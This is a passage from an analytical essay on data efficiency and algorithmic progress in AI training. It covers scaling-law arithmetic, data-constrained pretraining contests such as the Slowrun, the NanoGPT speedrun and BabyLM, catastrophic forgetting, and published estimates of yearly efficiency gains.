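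Patel replies that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they miss most of this data. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in much less language than his 200 million tokens. The example of blind people is good evidence that a person doesn't need a huge amount of visual data to become intelligent, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole matters little, because blind children still explore the world by touch, sound and movement, and choose what to explore next.

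### Why a larger network cannot close the gap

Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters. Patel puts the figures at about 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps, then, people learn from less data simply because their networks are larger. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how much this could explain:

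L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

At the best split of a compute budget, the network penalty, A/N^a, is b/a times the data penalty, B/D^b, so together they come to (1 + b/a) times the data penalty. If the network becomes infinitely large, its penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without raising the loss. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

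(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original estimates of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this factor is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. The constants E, A and B drop out, so the factor is the same for small and large budgets. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the factor to about 7. A network only the size of the brain would save less data. With the original exponents, making a network 20 times as large cuts the data it needs by a factor of 4.5.

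Smaller exponents would make the factor larger. If a and b were equal, the factor would be 2^(1/b), which is 32 for an exponent of 0.2 and about 1,000 for 0.1. To explain a gap of 100,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.06, far below the fitted values.

The possible saving also depends on the starting point, and many developers use far more text than the formula's 20 tokens per parameter. For a network trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a possible saving of about 200-fold. That is far too small to explain the gap in words, but it could explain much of the smaller gap that remains after counting what people take in through their senses.

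The derivation also assumes that the training method stays the same and that the network is trained on each piece of text once. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula supports this for language data, but it can't show what that curve looks like or whether modified versions of current methods could reach it.

### What a learner already knows

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers of self-driving cars have collected many millions of hours of driving. The teenager starts with 16 years of experience of moving objects and other people's behaviour, so the fair comparison is with a system that has had similar experience. Patel says even if one counts all 16 years, the cars have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. A car's network also has to be small enough to fit on the car's own computer, and smaller networks need more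 data.

In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much earlier experience helps people play a simple video game. People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects so that players couldn't tell from their appearance what they did, the game took more than 20 minutes. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning the original game came from knowledge they already had.

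Pretraining gives a language model earlier experience too. On this view, an adult learning a card game should be compared with a trained model that reads the rules in its context, and the gap between person and model can then disappear. For example, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person to work out most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

Patel objects that trained models still need enormous amounts of data to gain skills they can't pick up in context. He describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

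*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of further training a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters on 73 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 39%. That text is about 280 times as much language as a person encounters in childhood, but the model learned less mathematics from it than many teenagers learn at school.

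Developers also don't yet have a working method for giving machines general experience and then teaching them a skill in a few hours. If they could train a general learning algorithm on years of video, books and simulated worlds and then teach it to drive in 20 hours, that would be much easier than what the car companies have done. Earlier experience therefore explains part of the human advantage, but current methods don't turn such experience into equally fast learning in every field. Whether evolution should count as further pretraining is a separate question about the brain.

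### When the cost of data doesn't matter

A company can train a model once and run it billions of times. If collecting data and training cost $1 billion, that adds ten cents to each of ten billion sessions. Patel therefore thinks developers can be extremely wasteful with data and still make a large profit on common tasks. A developer can train a model on every public GitHub repository in weeks and then use it to serve millions of customers at once, though nobody would train a human programmer this way.

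This argument holds only where the data exist and many people want the same skill. It hardly applies to an engineer working on a one-off machine, or to a scientist whose experiments each take a month. Robots are an intermediate case. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work.

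Data efficiency is therefore a good guide to how well AI will handle the rare and unfamiliar systems that general modelling includes by definition, but not to how much work AI can take over.

### Using computing to replace text

According to Kim and colleagues, pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. They therefore asked how low a loss a model could reach if it were trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. That number of tokens happens to be close to Patel's figure for a childhood.

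The usual ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text are to train on it several times and to enlarge the network. Both eventually make the network worse at predicting new text, because it starts to memorise the training text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits).

Kim and colleagues made two changes. The first was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger networks always did better, and the loss followed the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is three times the one Hoffmann and colleagues found for network size, so conclusions from the Hoffmann formula may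 not carry over to repeated text.

The second change was to train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. Suppose the next word is "dial", and one network gives it a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8. The surprise is 1 bit for the first and 3 bits for the second, an average of 2. Averaging the probabilities gives 5/16, for a surprise of only 1.7 bits. Averaging partly cancels the networks' different mistakes. Together, three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

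Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large networks, Kim and colleagues estimated that both changes together would give a loss of 3.17, which the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best system they actually built, an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75.

Their tuning rule implies that each of the five networks made about 16 passes through the text, so training all five took about 80 times the compute of training one on a single pass. Each network is also 140 times as large as it would be under the Chinchilla recipe for 200 million tokens, so the ensemble took about 11,000 times as much compute as following that recipe would.

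Some of the computation needed to run an ensemble is avoidable. Kim and colleagues trained a single network with 300 million parameters partly on text that eight such networks had generated. It kept 83% of the improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run. In the mathematics experiment, these methods helped eight networks trained on about 4 billion tokens score slightly higher than the one trained on 73 billion.

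Fits to datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the fivefold saving stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows. If so, it would shrink a 100,000-fold gap to a 20,000-fold one.

### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main track has almost no limit on computing, while other tracks allow a fixed time on eight H100 graphics processors. The name contrasts it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

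Q Labs measures how much data an entry saves by comparing it with a standard model called nanochat, trained on different amounts of data from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Nanochat reaches a loss of 3.046 with a billion tokens, so an entry that reaches the same loss with 100 million needs a tenth of the data. The table's savings for the contest's records come from interpolating between nanochat's results.

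| Record (2026) | Loss | H100-hours | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour track, 26 April | 3.195 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Two-hour track, 4 May | 3.144 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited track, 19 March | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
| Unlimited track, 23 April | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

The record tenfold saving that Q Labs announced on 19 March used an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. That ensemble took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one pass of a standard model over the same text, which takes about 30 seconds on eight processors. The April ensemble took roughly 30,000 times as much. At the prices Q Labs quotes, the March ensemble cost about $1,300 and the April one about $4,200.

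Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, pushed the saving to 12.9 in June. Following Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many explanations, they looked for a cheap way to collect many different networks:

1. Training runs in cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle begins with large changes to the weights, which move the network away from its previous solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new one. The program saves a copy at the end.
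2. After the first eight cycles, each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the predictions of the copy before it. These contain more information than the text alone. The text might say that a radiator was "warm", while the earlier copy also gives high probabilities to "hot" and "cold".
3. A short piece of unseen text determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average. The best group of eight shared only two members with the eight copies that did best individually, because copies that make unusual mistakes are more useful in combination.

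This gave a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained networks. Without the second step, the loss was 3.028. The record of 2.987 came from five runs that together made 960 passes and saved 480 copies.

Those passes amount to reading 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as the 1.29 billion fresh tokens that nanochat would need. Each pass also took more computation than an ordinary one, because some layers ran five times and an earlier copy had to supply its predictions. On three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physics, where random guessing would get a third right, the final ensemble answered 66% of questions correctly, matching nanochat trained on 1.6 billion tokens.

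Much of the data saving took little compute. In tests by Mandal and colleagues, an ordinary training run of a network of this size reached a loss of 3.802 after one pass over the data and 3.365 after four. On the nanochat scale, these losses correspond to data savings by factors of 2.3 and 4.0, so hundreds of further passes and all the ensemble methods multiplied the saving by only about 3.

The contest records show similar diminishing returns. The unlimited record of 23 April used 277 times as much compute as the one-hour record and achieved twice the data saving. At that rate, raising the saving another tenfold would take more than 100 million times as much compute. But better methods could improve the rate. Between 26 February and 26 April, entrants in the one-hour track raised the saving from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold with only slightly longer runs, through many small changes such as shuffling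 the text differently and repeating certain layers.

Other researchers have changed what the network has to predict. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes diffusion language models as one response to the shortage of text. These models learn to fill in words hidden at random places. Because different words are hidden on each pass through a sentence, the network can learn from more passes before it starts to memorise the text.

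In games, a learner can replace some real play with simulated play. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a model of an Atari game and uses it to simulate the results of possible moves. After two hours of play, it beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 games. Simulation can't help much with parts of a game that the learner has never found, and EfficientZero V2 failed badly in games with rare rewards. In Private Eye, it scored 100, while the human reference score is about 70,000.

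### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge tests how well models learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and evaluate it on a fixed set of tests. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text, partly because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. The rules don't limit FLOP, so entrants can still use larger networks or more computation per word (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

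None of the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, a version of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The baseline scored 63.0 on the language tests, and the track's winner, a diffusion model, scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3. Ten times as much text raised the best score by only 4.7 points.

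Results varied greatly by skill. On a test that asks a model to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, some of the small models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on trillions of tokens. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, most scores were only a few points above the 50% expected from random guessing. Models also did worse than people on tasks that require understanding whole passages. So the data gap is small for English grammar, where 100 million words are nearly enough for a model too, and much larger for knowledge that a child gets partly from living in the world.

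Charpentier and colleagues also found that the amount of text was too small for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work showing that the internal mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times the language in a childhood. Needing this much data to acquire in-context learning complicates the reply that it is the fair comparison. But the data need not come from people, since the self-play learner described earlier picked up a simple form of in-context learning from computer-generated programs.

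BabyLM's savings in data took little computing. The GPT-BERT baseline for the larger track had 120 million parameters, and its ten passes over the training data took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Kim and colleagues used for their best ensemble. Among the 2025 entries in the two main tracks, those that used more compute did not reliably score higher. Changes to the network or the training task helped most. The most popular idea, presenting easy text before difficult text as parents and schools do, again helped less.

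BabyLM added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the official tests, which now compare models with people more closely. They check whether people read more slowly at words a model rates as unlikely, and whether models and children learn words in a similar order. One entrant's model card on FriendliAI gives its average score in the new track as about 45 to 47, compared with 38.9 for the best baseline. Small models are still improving on a fixed amount of text, but from a level well below a child's.

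### Learning after release

People also keep learning for decades without starting again. A deployed model's notes have to fit in its context. At 2,000 words an hour, a context of a million tokens would fill up in about nine working weeks. To make learning permanent, a developer has to change the model's weights, which is when catastrophic forgetting occurs.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1. An old skill works only if the first weight stays at 1, and a new skill requires the two to add up to 4. Training on the new skill alone changes both weights equally, so each becomes 2 and the old skill is lost. Weights of 1 and 3 would have supported both skills.

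One remedy is to keep training on some of the old data, which Li and Teng's theory also recommends. It works well, but it uses extra compute for every new lesson, and the developer has to store the old data. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (the sum over all weights of F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²)

Here w_i* is the value of weight i before the new lesson, F_i measures how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the first weight would have a large F and the second would have an F of zero, so training would change only the second. In a real network, many skills share the same weights, and fewer weights are free to change as lessons accumulate.

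A network can also get worse at learning new things. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end. Resetting a small number of little-used units throughout training prevented the decline, which gives some support to Sutton's optimism.

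Recent work has reduced forgetting in language models. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory entries. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the few entries that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Learning new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights.

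In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used in-context learning to train a model's weights. The model answers without a worked example, and training moves its predictions towards those it makes with the example in its context. This taught new skills better than ordinary training on the examples and caused much less forgetting, because the model learned from answers in its own style. It takes more computing, since the model must write out answers during training. It also depends on the model understanding the example in context, so it can make in-context learning permanent but can't replace it. The experiments covered a handful of skills in sequence, which is far less than a new employee learns in six months.

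## How fast learning algorithms have improved so far

Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient range from about 1.2-fold to 10-fold a year, which means that after a year developers can reach the same performance with between four-fifths and a tenth of the compute. The lowest figure covers only changes to networks and training procedures in small experiments, while the highest also includes better data and new stages of training. Between 2012 and 2023, most of the efficiency gain in language models that researchers can trace to particular algorithms came from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

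### Ways of measuring progress

One way to measure progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI did this for AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the training compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 15 months. The method is simple, but the result can depend on just a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that extrapolating from this pair gives progress of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

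A regression across many published models estimates how much scores rise with compute and how much they rise each year at fixed compute. Suppose scores rise by 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute and by 2 points a year at fixed compute. A year of progress then raises scores as much as multiplying compute by the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

Anson Ho and colleagues applied this method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, or about 20,000-fold in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year from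 a 2024 study. This range matches Ho's interval, so it is probably the same estimate and not independent support.

Ho's regression assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of Ho's estimate. A regression also can't separate the effect of a better learning algorithm from that of better training data, because both raise performance at the same compute.

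Ablations can separate the two. Researchers keep the data the same, remove or replace one innovation at a time, and measure how much more compute the altered network needs. But this is usually practical only for small networks, and researchers can miss innovations they didn't think to test.

### Looking for the missing gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the sources of the earlier estimate, which they put at 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers on web text and replaced five kinds of component with older versions:

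- the activation function, a formula that each unit applies to its input
- the positional encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens
- normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers within a reasonable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight changes are at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

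Most of the newer versions cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for three improvements they hadn't tested: better datasets (3-fold), better division of text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token (2-fold). This brought the total to 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

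They suspected that some innovations help more at larger scales, so they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the transformer's remaining loss fell in proportion to C^-0.093 and the LSTM's to C^-0.067, where C is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

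The newer components did not have this effect. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of them with older versions, the transformer's exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 recipe for dividing compute between network size and data brought another gain that depends on scale. It replaced a 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which made large networks too big for the amount of text they trained on. The two recipes give similar results for medium-sized training runs, but the difference grows with the amount of compute.

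Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new recipe 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

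The remaining 6.5-fold difference from the earlier estimate could come from better data, untested innovations, or errors in the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction lowers the total to 485-fold or raises it to 35,860-fold, and an earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might also reduce the transformer's advantage. The experiments are good evidence that this advantage grows with scale, but they only weakly support any estimate of its size in 2023.

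### Progress without new inventions

If the gains from an algorithm depend on scale, a regression can show steady progress even when nobody is inventing new algorithms. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger and larger models. Their lead over LSTMs trained with the same compute would have grown every year, and this would have appeared in the regression as algorithmic progress.

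The measured rate therefore depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

One remedy is to hold compute fixed, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does with the first version of the Gundlach results. The total gain is 155-fold at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold at the largest budgets, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, spreads that gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year.

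Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts networks as a constant 2-fold, but two other studies found that it grows with compute. One estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and the other a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, since the larger estimate is for less compute.

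### Estimates from benchmark scores

More recent regressions use benchmark scores instead of loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

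In their data, ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2. Progress shared across the industry roughly doubled the odds at fixed compute between the first and last parts of the period, which would raise a score from 20% to 33%. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would take 7.5 times as much. The midpoints of the two parts are about 20 months apart, so the progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

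Developers differed by much more than this. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics benchmark. Differences in learning algorithms are unlikely to explain such large gaps within one company. Training data aimed at the benchmark's subjects is a more plausible explanation. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, rely heavily on synthetic data.

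The compute used to train the best-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that scale matters far more at the frontier than proprietary methods. But how much a developer gains from extra compute depends on the learning algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that an LSTM would have needed about a 140,000-fold increase in compute to improve as much as a transformer does with a 5,000-fold increase.

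Efficiency gains mattered more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

A single benchmark soon becomes too easy to measure further progress, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. Capability rose by 0.168 points on average for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) increase in compute. Among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 points a year at fixed compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of progress at fixed compute raised capability about as much as using 6 times the compute.

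This result depends heavily on how much capability rises with compute, because the smaller that rise, the more compute it takes to match a given gain from better algorithms. Estimates from the separate Llama generations range from 4-fold to 20-fold, or from 1-fold to 50-fold after allowing for statistical error. Models with the best algorithms for their time, whether or not they were the most capable, improved by about 9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had to assume that gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

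Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, now guesses that the true figure is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. This includes post-training, the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. But he finds the estimate hard to explain, because it implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different.

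### How much of the progress is in the data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text that suits the tasks they want models to do. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger model, so distillation looks like a big gain in efficiency.

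Patel and Han's experiment is the most direct test of this argument so far. In it, better data was worth about three times as much as better models and training methods. The gains from data overlapped with those from models and training methods, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han directly measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

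Patel and Han's data gains may not carry over to frontier models, because small networks like theirs have little capacity to spare for poor text and so benefit most from filtering. Forethought cites a study that found unfiltered data works best given enough compute. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits the gains from better selection.

Better training data has helped too. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a common benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational text. OpenAI had used about 100 billion, though probably by repeating a much smaller collection about ten times. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that better text alone gave only a 2-fold to 4-fold improvement. Better filtering also does little for general modelling, since it changes what a model learns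 about without making it better at learning.

The table shows how much the estimates depend on what they count.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | Loss on text; includes better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | Loss; leaves out better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed 10^18 FLOP | 1.6-fold | Loss; leaves out better data |
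| Patel and Han, models and training methods | 1.24-fold | Benchmarks; small networks |
| Patel and Han, combined with data | 1.57-fold | Benchmarks; small networks |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | One benchmark; gains shared by all developers |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | Many benchmarks; frontier models |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | All training, including post-training |

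Patel and Han's model-only figure is much lower than the Gundlach figures partly because it starts in 2019, after the transformer had arrived.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows progress in more detail, because every record comes with its code. Contestants use eight H100 processors to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as they can. The starting point was a program by Karpathy that trained a 124-million-parameter model like the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. The record was 77.34 seconds by June, according to Wang (2026).

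A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but this overstates the pace of invention. Karpathy's program followed a design from 2019, so contestants could begin by adding improvements that others had already published. They had cut the time to three minutes by January 2025. Over the next 14 months it fell by a little more than half, a speedup of slightly under 2-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

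An analyst used Claude to help sort the 77 records by the origin and depth of their ideas, so the categories involve some judgement. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing techniques sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest by a factor of 1.6. Shallow and moderately difficult changes together made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea that originated in the contest, but about a third of the later ones did.

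The one early invention was Muon, an optimiser that evens out the changes to each matrix of weights so that a few directions don't dominate. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so its speedup in the contest was only a small part of its value.

From January to July 2025 the record stayed near three minutes, and improvements seemed to be running out. It then fell by about 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a contributor who doesn't work in AI, lists 16 changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds. One mixes a little of the previous token into each token, with a weight that training set at about 7%. Another cut the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56, which saved about 1.5 seconds for reasons nobody fully understands. By May 2026, saving 0.6 seconds was enough to set a record.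 *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students did this after dozens of failed experiments.

AI systems now also make improvements of this size. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had overlooked for months. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that mainly allows changes to the optimiser and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut the human record of 2,990 training steps to 2,930. These rules leave little room for a new kind of network, so the result doesn't show whether agents could find one.

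The speedrun is also a limited guide to large models. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged that some of its tricks work only at one scale. However, the gains looked similar when contributors tried the methods on a network with 1.5 billion parameters.

### A steady stream or a few large steps?

Most improvements are small, but most of the measured gain comes from a few large ones. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct at 2023 budgets. They conclude that architectures change rarely, with long periods of refinement in between, and that future progress may depend on finding new architectures.

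It is hard to say how often such steps occur. If they occur at random at a constant rate, observing one in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 gives a 95% confidence interval for the average gap of 2 to more than 400 years. Training models to reason at length, which spread in 2024, may be another such step. Epoch AI reports an estimate that this training improved early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as 10 times the compute would have. Forethought suspects that this gain depends on scale too, because reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

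Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer, have improved efficiency less than 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. He thinks many larger claims involve double counting. For example, a company may buy more chips, lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and recover it with better software. It may then count that recovery as algorithmic progress on top of its growth in compute.

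Byrnes thinks this supports the view that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do. The opposing view is that each approach leaves room for improvements worth several orders of magnitude, which take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and if he is right about how quickly approaches mature, it could become efficient soon after its discovery. He considers the history of language models only weak evidence that approaches mature this quickly. The speedrun's recovery after its plateau is some evidence against him, since six months of little improvement didn't mean the contestants were close to the limit. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that architectures and optimisers were changing faster than between 2022 and 2024.

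Large steps can also be hard to recognise at first. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer was only about six times as efficient as an LSTM, and careful tuning of an older method can hide part of such an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A paper with unimpressive results could therefore already contain a better algorithm for general modelling. But such an algorithm becomes harder to overlook as budgets grow. Forethought notes that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

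### Compute efficiency and data efficiency

These estimates measure savings in compute, but people's clearest advantage over machines is that they need less data. A saving in compute often brings a smaller saving in data. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows as the square of the number of tokens. If a better algorithm keeps this ratio and needs a hundredth of the compute, it needs a tenth of the data. Even a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency would then reduce the data needed only about 150-fold, far less than the 100,000-fold gap between how much language models and people learn from.

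Some gains in compute efficiency come from using more data. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the 2020 recipe with a 2023 compute budget would call for a network with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens. The 2022 recipe reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute but four times as much text, by training a network with 3.2 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens. Extra compute can also reduce the amount of text needed. Q Labs' Slowrun achieved a tenfold saving in text by using roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

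The speedrun tests data efficiency more than it appears to, because the network's size is nearly fixed and a large cut in the number of operations has to come mainly from training on fewer tokens. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only about 1.1-fold from doing them faster. For published models, Ho's 2024 regression attributed most of the progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the analysis could reverse this result.

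None of these measures tests how well a model can predict or represent an unfamiliar system. The switch from LSTMs to transformers brought the largest measured gain in compute efficiency, but its effect on general modelling is unclear. Transformers did better than LSTMs on Grau-Moya and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, but worse than an LSTM in Vafa and colleagues' test with a marker on a line.

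## The human brain as evidence of what is possible and what it costs

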